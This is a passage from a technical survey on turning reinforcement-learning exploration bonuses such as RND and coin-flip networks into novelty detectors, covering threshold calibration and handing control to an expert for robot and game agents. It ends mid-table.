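Even without forgetting, RND's error has no fixed relation to the number of visits. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how fast it falls depends on how the network and its optimizer learn. In the wide-network theory, for example, each step of training on a single input removes a constant fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 1%, the squared error falls to 13% of its initial value after 100 steps and to about two billionths after 1,000. A bonus of 1/√N would be 0.1 and 0.03 at those points.

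Lobel and colleagues compared several bonuses with true visit counts in a 42 × 42 grid world that the agent sees as images. After 100,000 steps, pseudo-counts from PixelCNN gave states visited once the same bonus as states visited 25 times, although the correct bonus for N visits is 1/√N, which gives 1 and 0.2. RND followed the correct trend better, but with a lot of scatter, and its bonus fell more steeply than 1/√N at high counts. Results were similar in a taxi game, where a random policy collected the data for every method.

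The steep fall would not hurt a detector, because it keeps the states in the same order and engineers can compensate by lowering the threshold. The scatter is harmful because it gives different scores to states with the same number of visits, and no threshold can correct that.

Another possible problem is that very long training weakens the novelty signal. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists among RND's serious drawbacks that the signal disappears over time as the predictor adapts and generalizes. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes bonuses that become indistinguishable as training progresses. Forgetting raises the scores of familiar states and excessive generalization lowers those of unfamiliar ones, so both reduce the gap a detector needs. In theory, more training on fixed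 data would not close this gap for infinitely wide networks, because the error stays above zero away from the data.

### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues designed the Coin Flip Network (CFN) so that its output tracks how many times the agent has visited a state. On each visit, the training code flips d fair coins, records each result as 1 or −1 and stores the list as a label for the state. The network learns to predict the label from the state. Since the flips are random, its best prediction is the average of all labels stored for that state.

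Let z be the average of n flips x₁, …, xₙ of one coin. Its expected square is

E[z²] = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ] = n/n² = 1/n

because the product of two different flips is 0 on average, while each flip multiplied by itself is 1. With two visits, the flips agree half the time, which makes z² equal to 1. Otherwise they cancel and z² is 0. The average is 1/2, as it should be. The novelty score combines all d coins:

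score(s) = √(‖f(s)‖² / d) ≈ 1/√N(s)

where f(s) is the network's output. Lobel and colleagues used 20 coins. Their formula for the variance implies that even a perfectly trained network's estimate of 1/n would then have a standard deviation of about 32% of its value at high counts. The score of a state with 400 visits would typically lie between 0.042 and 0.058. More coins would reduce the noise.

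CFN's score requires no trial update, unlike a density-based pseudo-count, but it counts only the visits still in storage. Lobel and colleagues found that with a short memory, frequently visited states drop out and eventually look new again. For *Montezuma's Revenge* they stored 20 million visits and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments. A full run lasted 50 million steps, so by the end the network would count only the most recent 40%.

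One suggestion for a later version is to discard the most familiar states first. This would save memory during exploration but could ruin the detector. Cutting a state's stored visits from 10,000 to 100 raises its score from 0.01 to 0.1, enough to cause an alarm in one of the states the agent knows best.

CFN has a more basic problem with states the agent has never visited. Lobel and colleagues noticed that its score tends to be close to 0 when a state is very different from the training data, which is also the score of a state with an enormous count. To fix this, they add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that its average square is 1 on the data. A new state then starts with a pseudo-count of about 1, and training cancels the random part in the states the agent visits.

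A linear version shows why CFN needs both parts. The robot with speed and tilt sensors has only two training readings, (1, 0) and (2, 0). If their coin flips are c₁ and c₂, the best linear fit has slope (c₁ + 2c₂)/5, and its expected squared output at speed v is v²/5. The table compares the expected squared scores of linear RND and linear CFN when the fixed random weights have variance σ² and CFN's trainable weights start at zero.

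| Speed | Tilt | RND | CFN without the random network | CFN with the random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 50σ² | 0.2 | 0.2 + 25σ² |

As before, RND misses the extreme speed. CFN detects it because its coin flips follow no pattern, so its slope is mostly noise, and the effect of that noise grows with speed. Without the random network, CFN does not respond to tilt at all, because tilt never varied in the data. In this small model, the full CFN detects both anomalies. Deep networks generalize less predictably, so this result is a reason to test CFN as a detector but is not evidence that it works as one.

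*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies CFN to text that language models write while solving arithmetic and geometry problems. It treats a high score on a token (a word or part of a word) as a sign that the network has accumulated little evidence about similar representations. In its examples, the score varies within each response, but this alone doesn't show that high-scoring tokens are more often wrong.

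### Counting with many random networks

Yang and colleagues recover counts with distributional RND (DRND), which modifies RND to use many fixed target networks instead of one. At each visit, the training code picks one target at random and moves the predictor's output towards that target's output. After n visits, the best prediction f is the average of the n target outputs drawn.

Suppose the targets' outputs for a state have mean μ and variance σ². The expected value of f² is μ² + σ²/n, so

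y = (f² − μ²) / σ²

is equal to 1/n on average. The targets never change, so the code can calculate μ and σ² for any state at any time.

If two targets output 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. After the first visit f is 1 or 3, so y is −3 or 5. The average is 1, as required, but each estimate is far off, and a negative y has no real square root. Yang and colleagues note that this estimate varies a lot when n is small, so their bonus is a weighted sum of √y and the squared distance between f and μ. The distance term matters more for rarely visited states, and late in training it is about a hundred times smaller than the other term.

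*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by a team that overlaps with DRND's. The team argues that DRND still lacks a direct theoretical connection to counts and that its number of targets must be tuned carefully. They instead draw the labels from a normal distribution and estimate 1/n by (f − μ)²/σ². This estimate is never negative, and they prove that its variance is no larger than that of DRND's estimate. In the example with two targets, it would be exactly 1 after the first visit. If μ is 0 and the labels are coin flips, the formula becomes CFN's. Lobel and colleagues had already proved that coin flips give the least noisy estimate of this kind, though the advantage over normal labels disappears as visits accumulate.

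Yang and colleagues trained DRND and RND on 100 random datasets. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each method's pattern of bonuses was from the ideal 1/√n. The divergence averaged 0.048 for DRND and 0.095 for RND. The reported spread was about 0.04 for each method, so DRND was closer to the ideal on average but not necessarily on every dataset.

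Before training, DRND's bonuses were also closer to uniform, with a divergence of 0.007 compared with 0.038 for RND. This could matter more to a detector than the final count, because in the wide-network theory, the error on a completely unfamiliar input stays near its random initial value. An uneven start can therefore leave some unfamiliar inputs with low scores by chance. But in Yang and colleagues' linear analysis, the expected initial distance between f and μ is proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of targets, so even infinitely many targets would only halve the differences between inputs.

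### Accurate counts or a clean gap

The guarantees for CFN and DRND apply to states the agent has visited at least once. The quantity 1/n is undefined when n is 0, and training doesn't directly determine the network's output for a state outside the data. A closer match to 1/√n is therefore only indirect evidence that a score will detect unseen states.

Large counting errors do no harm if the aim is only to separate seen states from unseen ones. Suppose familiar states have between 100 and 10,000 visits and so score between 0.1 and 0.01, while unseen states score close to 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the score underestimated every count by a factor of ten, the highest familiar score would be 0.32, and the same threshold would still work.

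In one experiment, Lobel and colleagues replaced all of CFN's coin flips with zeros. The trainable network then only has to cancel the output of the fixed random one, which makes the method very similar to RND. States with more than one visit received almost no bonus, whether the agent had been there twice or hundreds of times. The bonus is therefore useless for counting visits, but it could be used to detect unseen states. States with exactly one visit split into a high-bonus group and a low-bonus group. Lobel and colleagues think the low-bonus states were visited earlier, so training had already sampled them.

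When Lobel and colleagues removed both the random network and the extra training on rare states, CFN's counts remained accurate for states with more than five visits but not for very new ones. A detector built from that version could pass every check on familiar data and still miss the most unfamiliar inputs.

Counts are useful when engineers also want a warning in places the agent has seen only a few times. Suppose the agent entered a stairwell 20 times in 50 million steps, too rarely for the policy to learn much there. The stairwell's count-based score of 0.22 would raise an alarm at the 0.05 threshold. An RND predictor trained to convergence could miss the stairwell because its error is close to zero wherever it has trained.

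## Novelty in features that do not matter to the task

A novelty score computed from camera images could raise an alarm when a change does not affect the task and stay low when one does. If a company paints its grey warehouse walls green, every image is new, but a robot that steers by lines on the floor can drive as before. If the robot's brakes fail while the walls are still grey, every image is familiar, but the robot can no longer stop. More accurate visit counts would not prevent either error.

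*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes two ways novelty can mislead exploration. A state can look new even though the agent should already know exactly what to do there. A state can also differ only slightly from a common one and still require the agent to find out what works.

Whether a change matters depends on the policy as well as the task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on one level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then continued training them on others. For agents whose bonus came from predicting random features of the next screen, the earlier training helped on another daytime level but not on a level with night colours. The night level was also harder, so colour may not be the only cause. Colours don't affect the rules of the game, but a network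 that has only seen blue skies may still depend on colour. An alarm about green walls is therefore false only if the policy ignores wall colour.

### The noisy television

The best-known example of irrelevant novelty is a television showing static. Many exploration bonuses reward the agent for errors in predicting the next observation:

i = ‖ŝ − s′‖

where ŝ is the prediction and s′ is what the agent then observes. If the screen has 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction for every pixel is 0.5. Every pixel is then off by 0.5, so the error is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, however long the agent watches. An agent that seeks out prediction errors may never leave the television.

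Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave agents an action that changed the channel. The only reward was in the last room. The agents learned much more slowly with the television, although some still reached the reward consistently after long training.

RND's fixed target avoids part of this problem. If the television switches at random between ten still pictures, the next picture remains unpredictable, but RND's predictor can learn the target's output for all ten. Its error then falls, so the television no longer registers as novel.

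The 2024 paper *BAMDP Shaping* explains that, with one exploration signal, a few preset images would not distract the agent, but an endless series of new ones could trap it forever.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested RND on endless new images in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. There are 2^200 possible patterns, so a repeat was practically impossible. A separate network learned to predict the patterns from the agent's experience, and its error on the left half after 35,000 steps measured how useful that experience was.

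| Source of the agent's bonus | Final error on the left half |
|---|---|
| Error in predicting the pattern | 7.11 |
| RND on the pattern | 6.84 |
| No bonus, random movement | 2.35 |
| RND on the cell's row and column | 2.22 |

RND failed almost as badly as ordinary prediction error when its input was the pattern, but did about as well as random movement when its input was the cell's position. The second version avoided this failure because its designers had removed the irrelevant pixels from the input.

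RND's error on static is epistemic in a narrow sense, because each pattern has one correct answer and more training could reduce the error. But the predictor would be learning a random function of the static, which is useless for the task. Learning it completely could even ruin the detector. In the linear model of RND, 200 independent patterns span the space of 200-pixel images, so a predictor that had learned them all would have zero error on every possible image, including images of real hazards.

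A robot that passes a video advertisement every day may keep giving it a high novelty score if the advertisement keeps changing. If engineers then raise the threshold to stop the false alarms, the detector may miss hazards with lower scores.

### A bonus that follows density instead of uncertainty

Osband and colleagues' objection to density-based bonuses applies even in environments without a television. These bonuses work well only when the density model generalizes in a way that suits the task, and the model doesn't learn to do this from the task because it is trained without rewards.

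Their example is a linear bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. A list of features, x, describes each action, and its reward is

r = x · θ* + noise

where θ* is a list of unknown weights. Before any trials, suppose each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ. If the noise has variance σ², the standard deviation of the expected reward after a series of trials is

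u(x) = √( xᵀ (XᵀX/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹ x )

The matrix X has one row for each action tried, and I is the identity matrix. This is the agent's uncertainty about the reward of x.

Take two features, set λ and σ² to 1, and suppose the agent has tried the action (1, 0) 100 times. The matrix in brackets is then diagonal, with entries 101 and 1, so

u(x) = √( x₁²/101 + x₂² )

Suppose a density model counts each trial as 1 at (1, 0) and as exp(−distance²/2) at other actions. The table compares the usual bonus, 1/√N̂, with the uncertainty about the reward.

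| Action | Distance from (1, 0) | Count N̂ | Bonus | Uncertainty about reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (4, 0) | 3 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 61 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The two measures agree on the action the agent has tried but rank the other two in opposite order. The reward of (4, 0) is four times the first weight, which the agent has measured well. The reward of (1, 1) also depends on the second weight, about which the agent has no data. A detector using the bonus would be more likely to flag (4, 0), even though the reward of (1, 1) is 2.5 times as uncertain.

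An agent can also be uncertain about rewards without being uncertain about which action is best. If green walls add the same unknown amount to the reward of every action, all the rewards are uncertain but the best action does not change.

The mismatch grows with the number of features. Osband and colleagues estimate that covering the space of actions to within a distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε^d trials for d features, while an efficient learner needs on the order of d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is about ten billion trials compared with about ten. A density score could therefore stay high on many actions whose rewards the agent could already predict.

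However, the low uncertainty at (4, 0) is justified only if the reward is linear. If large values of the first feature have some other effect, the density score correctly marks (4, 0) as unfamiliar. A similar assumption of linearity is why the linear RND robot wrongly treated a speed of 100 as familiar after training at speeds of 1 and 2. For a safety monitor, some unnecessary alarms may be better than a wrong assumption about how the task generalizes.

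Osband and colleagues instead train an ensemble of Q-functions on the observed rewards. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one, so the members tend to disagree where they have no data. Their disagreement is about expected returns, so it should depend on features relevant to the task.

In a test where only one exact sequence of moves earned a reward, this ensemble scaled to much larger problems than a bonus based on true visit counts. This is limited evidence for the objection, because the test measured exploration rather than detection, and the paper suggests that the count bonus may instead have done worse because it passes uncertainty back inefficiently over many steps.

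A better measure of similarity would depend on the task. Ali Taïga and colleagues describe a grouping that merges two states only if every action has nearly the same reward in both and nearly the same chance of leading to each group. With a tolerance of 0.05, a grey corridor and a green one would share a group if the robot drives equally well in both, but a corridor where braking works 99% of the time would be in a different group from one where it works 30% of the time. But a deployed agent can't apply this test to a state it has just entered, because it doesn't yet know the rewards and transitions there.

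### Choosing what the score can see

Engineers can still choose which features the score receives. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) divides the things that can change an observation into three groups:

- things the agent controls
- things it can't control but that can affect it, such as another vehicle
- things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as moving leaves

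Good features for curiosity would represent the first two groups and ignore the third. According to the paper, visit counts have the same problem with leaves as prediction errors do.

Raw pixels include all three groups, and the largest changes can easily be the least important. If new paint changes 3,000 pixels by 0.1 each and a small obstacle changes 20 pixels by 0.8 each, the sum of squared differences is 30 for the paint and 12.8 for the obstacle. Burda, Edwards and colleagues found that predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment where they compared feature types, and suspected that small irrelevant details dominated the errors.

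A separate random encoder reduces the image to fewer numbers without any information about the task, so it may mix wall colour and obstacles in any proportion. Random features still worked well for exploration. Agents using them collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% of 48 Atari games. Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve much of the relevant information, so the result may not carry over to a robot's camera.

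Another option is an encoder that learns to identify which action led from one observation to the next. Wall colour doesn't help with this, so the encoder can ignore it. Agents using these features beat the random agent in 75% of the games, and their earlier training helped them even on the *Mario* level with night colours. But the curiosity study warns that such features may leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect. For example, a robot's encoder could ignore an approaching forklift because the forklift doesn't help it identify the robot's action.

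Features from the policy's own encoder are the most directly tied to the task because the policy acts on them. The encoder changes throughout training, which makes it awkward to use for an exploration bonus, but engineers can freeze it afterwards. Römer and colleagues computed RND on such frozen features because they expected anomalies in them to indicate failure better than anomalies in raw observations.

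However, the policy's features also contain irrelevant detail. *ActProbe* (2026), which detects failures from a robot's actions, found that features from deep inside policies mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour. This made them hard for a small detector to use and limited how well the detector transferred to other tasks.

A more selective approach uses one feature with a known connection to the task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) extracts an estimate of task progress from robot policies that take images and instructions as input. In its tests, the estimate stopped advancing as soon as the robot entered an unfamiliar state. If green walls didn't slow the robot down, the estimate could keep advancing and avoid the false alarm. The unfamiliar states in the tests came from deliberately added noise, so the tests don't show how the estimate would respond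 to harmless changes.

### When the encoder discards the hazard

An encoder that ignores irrelevant features can also miss a hazard that was absent from training. Suppose the warehouse floor was always dry in training, so floor reflections never helped the policy choose an action. If the encoder discards reflections, a wet floor and a dry one have the same embedding. RND, a density model and a visit counter would then each give both floors the same score.

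*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse as the encoder mapping some unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which gives both the same density in feature space. A better density model can't separate them because the encoder has already removed the difference.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that collapse must occur in an idealized image classifier. All the training images come from one domain, such as X-rays, and the classifier learns to name a disease. Training minimizes

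I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where x is the image, z the embedding and y the label. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the value of information about the label. Since every training image is an X-ray, features that only identify it as an X-ray don't help predict the disease. Keeping them would raise the first term without improving the second, so the best embedding contains no information about them.

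Real networks compress less completely. In a simple encoder that adds up w₁ × (distance to the shelf) and w₂ × (wetness of the floor), wetness is always 0 in training. Gradient descent therefore leaves w₂ at its random initial value, and a wet floor still changes the embedding. But many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step. If the weights shrink by 0.1% per step, w₂ falls to about 0.005% of its initial value after 10,000 steps, and a wet floor barely changes the embedding.

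The effect is strong in experiments on classifiers. Yang, Kar and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector handled 95% of one group of images correctly, then measured its error rate on the other group. With a model trained on medical images, the error rate for handwritten digits was 53%, even though the two kinds of image look nothing alike.

Features from a network pretrained on varied images, without further training on the narrow domain, had the opposite weakness. Their error rate was 0.9% for images from other domains but 79.7% for new classes within the same domain. The proposed solution first uses the pretrained features to reject images from the wrong domain, then uses the classifier's own features to detect new classes among the rest.

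A robot could combine two scores in the same way, although the general score might bring back false alarms about the walls. The evidence comes from classifiers, which only have to preserve enough information to choose a label. A policy may need more detail to control movement, so its encoder might collapse less. No published test appears to measure this for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

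### Familiar states with changed dynamics

Even an encoder that keeps every visible detail can't reveal failed brakes if the robot looks the same whether or not its brakes work. In one of the curiosity experiments, two agents playing *Pong* kept a rally going so long that they reached a limit of the game emulator. The emulator stopped responding to their actions, and the background began to change colour at random. A score based on single screens might have detected this failure from the colours, but it could have missed a failure that affected only the controls, because each screen could have looked ordinary.

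*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) observes that RND removes dynamics from the prediction problem. This protects RND from unpredictable transitions, but it also means that RND can miss a change in dynamics, such as the delayed observations on the simulated lander.

Adding information to the input can help, but only if it is the right information. Suppose a robot normally drives at a speed of 1 and slows to 0.5 within one step when it brakes. After the brakes fail, its speed stays at 1. The table shows the input that each of four kinds of score would receive.

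| Input to the score | Input after the failure | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|
| State | Speed 1 | Yes |
| State and action | Speed 1, brake | Yes |
| Two successive states | Speed 1, then 1 | Yes, in normal driving |
| State, action and next state | Speed 1, brake, then 1 | No |

Only the complete transition, meaning the state, action and next state together, is new. Adding just the action to the detector's input would help if the policy responded oddly to a familiar state, but braking at a speed of 1 is normal. Successive states without the action would be enough to detect some other faults, such as weaker gravity that makes a dropped object fall too slowly. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) tries to build a detector on transitions.

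Engineers can score a transition in two main ways. They can give RND the state, action and next state together as one input, which keeps its target fixed but gives it many more combinations to learn. They can also use the error of a dynamics model, as the best detector on the lander did. This detects the brake failure directly, but it brings back the noisy television problem, in which random transitions keep scoring as novel.

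Mavor-Parker and colleagues address this by training a network to predict both the next observation and the variance of its own error. They subtract a multiple η of the predicted variance from the squared error:

score = (s′ − ŝ)² − η × predicted variance

and average the result over all parts of the observation. With η = 1, a pixel of static has a squared error of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is 0. When the brakes fail, the network predicts a speed of 0.5 and observes 1, which is also a squared error of 0.25. If the speed after braking normally has a variance of 0.01, the score is 0.24. The two errors are equally large, but only the brake failure produces a high score.

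In small simulated buildings with a television the agent could control, the agent kept exploring with this bonus but not with ordinary prediction error. Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network to predict the error that will remain after learning, and subtract that prediction. The second network's estimate for the random half of their grid came within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps. Both studies tested exploration, so they don't show whether the corrections remain accurate on unfamiliar transitions after training. If the network predicts a variance of 0.25 for the failed brakes, the score is 0 and the detector misses the failure.

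Some failures don't show up in any single transition. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives the example of a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Each movement can be smooth and consistent with the one before, so a monitor has to follow the task for longer to detect that the robot isn't making progress. The thesis therefore uses one detector for erratic actions and another that checks the video for lack of progress.

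## Setting the alarm threshold and handing over control

Any novelty score needs a threshold before it can raise an alarm. If a score estimates 1/√N accurately, engineers can choose a visit count and convert it to a threshold. For example, 400 visits gives a threshold of 0.05. RND errors have no fixed relation to visit counts. Doubling every output of both networks would quadruple every error without adding any information, and a second RND with different random weights would give different errors on the same frames. Engineers therefore have to derive an RND threshold from calibration rollouts.

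Some other scores come with a threshold from statistical theory. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) took 50 features from a game-playing policy and measured each frame's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average of normal frames, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the features. If the features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 67.5 on the squared distance flags 5% of normal frames.

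The real false alarm rate can be quite different from the expected 5%, so even a threshold based on theory needs checking on normal episodes. Half the frames in the tests were abnormal. In the racing game *Enduro*, the detector classified 99.4% of frames correctly when the abnormal ones contained small changes designed to mislead the policy. Even if all its mistakes were false alarms, it flagged only 1.2% of normal frames. A version that is less sensitive to outliers in its calibration data classified 95.9% of frames correctly in five of six *Enduro* tests. Because the figure was the same in all five, this version probably caught every abnormal frame, which would put its false alarm rate at 8.2%.

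### False alarms per step and per episode

The simplest calibration pools the scores from all steps of the calibration rollouts and sets the threshold at a high percentile. At the 99th percentile, 1% of normal steps raise an alarm. If the steps were independent, only 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of normal 500-step episodes would finish without a false alarm.

Successive frames look alike, so real scores are not independent and high scores come in runs. If each false alarm lasts ten steps, the same 1% amounts to one run every two episodes on average. About 39% of normal episodes then contain at least one run, which is still far too many for most uses.

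A benchmark can use a looser threshold. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) sets most of its thresholds at the 95th percentile for episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps, so a normal episode has 25 to 50 flagged steps. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, but an operator could hardly work with that many false alarms.

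To control false alarms per episode, engineers can record the highest score in each normal episode and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maxima exceeds it. This works regardless of how successive steps are related, but it takes many episodes. If normal episodes are interchangeable, a new one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the highest of n recorded maxima, and conformal methods use this to guarantee a false alarm rate. Setting the threshold at the highest of 20 maxima therefore gives a rate of about 5%, and reaching 1% this way takes 99 episodes.

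A threshold on an episode's maximum score has to be high, so it misses anomalies that raise every score a little. Suppose normal RND scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a smudge on the lens raises the mean to 1.3. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 3.05 causes a false alarm in 1% of 500-step episodes. It would catch the smudge in only about 11% of episodes, even if the smudge was there throughout.

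Nasvytis and colleagues argue for adding up the evidence instead. Their rule is a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test and keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

where A_t is the score at step t and Ā is the average normal score. The total rises when scores are above average and falls when they are below, but it can't drop below zero. The threshold comes from the highest total in each normal episode, with a target of false alarms in 1% of episodes. In the example, this threshold would be about 31. The smudge adds 0.3 per step on average, so the alarm would go off after roughly 100 steps.

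In the published pseudocode, the totals can fall below zero during calibration but not after deployment. For the same scores, the deployed total is therefore never lower than the calibration total and often higher, so more than 1% of normal episodes could raise an alarm unless the released code differs. The threshold also depends on episode length, because a normal total varies more in longer episodes.

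Accumulation can't make up for a score that barely responds to a change. Nasvytis and colleagues applied the rule to two detectors, neither of them RND, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the task changed severely, a dynamics model raised the alarm within three steps on average. When the changes were minor, it took between 76 and 200 steps, while the other detector, which used time-series features, took 42 to 48.

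A score that drifts during normal episodes needs a further correction. Mittag and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation of normal scores at each time step. They convert each new score to the number of standard deviations from the mean for that step, then average the last 20 results. For their detector, which scores transitions, the averaging raised the AUROC by 0.040 on medium-strength faults, and the per-step correction raised it by 0.009.

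Engineers could treat an RND score the same way if episodes follow a fixed schedule. A delivery robot that waits a minute for a lift falls behind that schedule, so the profile would compare its scores with those of the wrong steps.

### A trial on *Breakout*

Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested almost exactly the idea of keeping an exploration score as an alarm. They trained an agent on a configurable version of *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, always with a black background. They trained an RND alongside the agent on the same frames for all 20 million steps, but didn't give the agent its error as a reward.

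Both RND networks received features from the policy's encoder, because Selby and Staley wanted the score to respond to changes that affect the agent's behaviour. The encoder kept learning throughout, so the predictor had to adapt to slowly changing inputs. The score at each step is the mean of the 256 differences between the two networks' outputs. Selby and Staley don't mention squaring these differences, and without squaring, differences of 0.3 and −0.3 would cancel out even though the networks disagree on both outputs.

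The score becomes an alarm as follows:

1. The trained policy plays 250 episodes in the training environment, and the code computes the average score of each.
2. From these 250 averages, the code computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. In a new episode, it updates an estimate ô of that episode's average score at every step.
4. It computes z = |ô − μ| / σ.
5. It converts z into a probability, d = 2(1 − Φ(z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

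The result d is the share of normal episodes whose average score should lie further from μ than this one. An estimate one standard deviation away gives a d of 0.32, and one three standard deviations away gives 0.0027. A threshold such as 0.005 therefore means the same thing in every environment, unlike a threshold on the raw RND error. But only about one of the 250 calibration episodes should be that extreme, which is too few to check the threshold directly, so its meaning depends on the assumption that episode averages follow a normal distribution.

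The probability is two-sided, so unusually low scores also count as anomalies. This could help detect inputs like the blurred photographs that had lower RND errors than sharp ones.

The estimate in step 3 comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements:

ô ← ô + K(o_t − ô)

Here o_t is the new score and K is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the estimate becomes more certain. If the filter models the episode's average as constant, the estimate soon behaves like a plain running average.

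Smoothing prevents alarms over single high scores, but it makes early decisions unreliable. Suppose normal episodes last 1,000 steps, the scores are independent, and episode averages differ only through noise. After ten steps, the running average would have a standard deviation of 10σ, and z would exceed 3 in about 76% of normal episodes. The alarm therefore needs a delay before its first decision.

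The running average is also slow to detect anomalies that start late, because it includes all the earlier normal steps. If the score rises by 10σ after 500 normal steps, the average takes about 214 more steps to rise by 3σ. The trial didn't test this case, because the background had its new colour from the start of each episode.

Selby and Staley compared the average scores of 100 episodes at each of seven grey levels, from 0 (the black used in training) to 90. With plain RND, the distributions overlapped so much that only severe changes stood out. They suspected that the predictor was extrapolating too well to slightly lighter backgrounds, so they replaced the target's output p with sin(βp).

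The sine can help reveal large shifts. Suppose one of the target's outputs, p, stays between −0.1 and 0.1 during training, and the predictor learns to continue it in a straight line. Without the sine, that line may still be right when p reaches 1. With the sine and β = 3, the training outputs lie almost exactly on the line 3p, but at p = 1 the line gives 3 and the target gives sin 3, or 0.14, so the squared error is about 8.2. At p = 0.2 the squared error is only about 0.001, so a small shift would still go unnoticed.

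A larger β makes the target bend sooner but harder to learn on familiar frames. A β of 3 separated the backgrounds best among the eight values, from 1 to 10, that Selby and Staley tried. Jeong and colleagues later faced a similar trade-off when they chose the length of the cosine waves in their target.

With β = 3, the alarm clearly detected grey levels from 30 upwards. Level 15, which is nearly black on the usual scale of 0 to 255, was still hard to detect. In one episode at that level, d fell far enough at about step 50 to switch off the policy at a threshold of 0.005. Selby and Staley present single episodes and give no detection or false alarm rates.

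The trial shows that an RND trained alongside an agent can detect a change in its surroundings, but the only change tested was background colour. Selby and Staley left altered dynamics for later work because such changes might barely show in the image features. They also chose β = 3 by looking at the same grey levels on which they then tested the alarm, which engineers couldn't do without examples of the coming change. They acknowledge this limit and note that nobody can predict all the changes an agent will meet in the real world.

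Selby and Staley also don't report whether the agent played worse on the new backgrounds. Their poster simply defines unfamiliar states as unsafe. The agent may have scored as many points on grey as on black, in which case switching it off would have gained nothing, so the trial doesn't test premise 4.

### Giving control to an expert and taking it back

A detector that switches off a policy also needs a rule for switching it back on. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, use an RND score for both decisions. In their method, RND-DAgger, a policy learns by imitating an expert, who takes over only in unfamiliar states:

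1. The policy and the RND predictor train on a small set of expert demonstrations.
2. The policy acts until the score exceeds a threshold λ.
3. The expert takes control, and the code records the expert's states and actions.
4. The policy gets control back once the score has stayed at or below λ for W steps in a row.
5. After a set number of expert steps, the policy and the predictor train again on all the expert data, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

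The threshold λ is a multiple of the average score on the training data, and Biré and colleagues settled on a factor of 2 in all three of their environments. That would be a low threshold for a deployed alarm. If scores on familiar inputs followed an exponential distribution, for example, 13.5% of them would exceed twice their average and trigger false alarms.

The expert keeps control until W scores in a row are low, where W is called the minimal expert time. Without this minimum, an expert might steer a car away from a wall for one step, lose control as soon as the score dipped, and have to step in again immediately. In the racing game, W was 30, or three seconds at ten actions per second. Every score above λ restarts the count, so false alarms delay the return of control. If familiar steps exceed λ independently of one another, getting 30 low scores in a row takes about 35 steps on average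 when 1% of them exceed it, and about 226 when 10% do.

The environments were HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), a racing game called RaceCar, and a 3D maze in which a character walks to a random goal. In most experiments a program played the expert, so that Biré and colleagues could repeat each one eight times. They compared RND-DAgger with four methods:

- Behavioural cloning imitates a fixed set of demonstrations.
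- DAgger asks for the expert's action in every state the learner visits.
- Ensemble-DAgger calls the expert when several policies disagree with one another or when their average action is far from the expert's.
- Lazy-DAgger also compares the policy's action with the expert's, but returns control only below a second, lower threshold.

| Method | RaceCar laps completed | HalfCheetah return | Maze goals reached | Expert takeovers (RaceCar / HalfCheetah / Maze) |
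|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 88.3% | 2,455 | 36.7% | – |
| DAgger | 94.0% | 2,343 | 45.0% | – |
| Lazy-DAgger | 93.9% | 2,314 | 57.5% | 3,437 / 312 / 1,238 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 95.2% | 2,489 | 62.6% | 2,785 / 1,452 / 2,871 |
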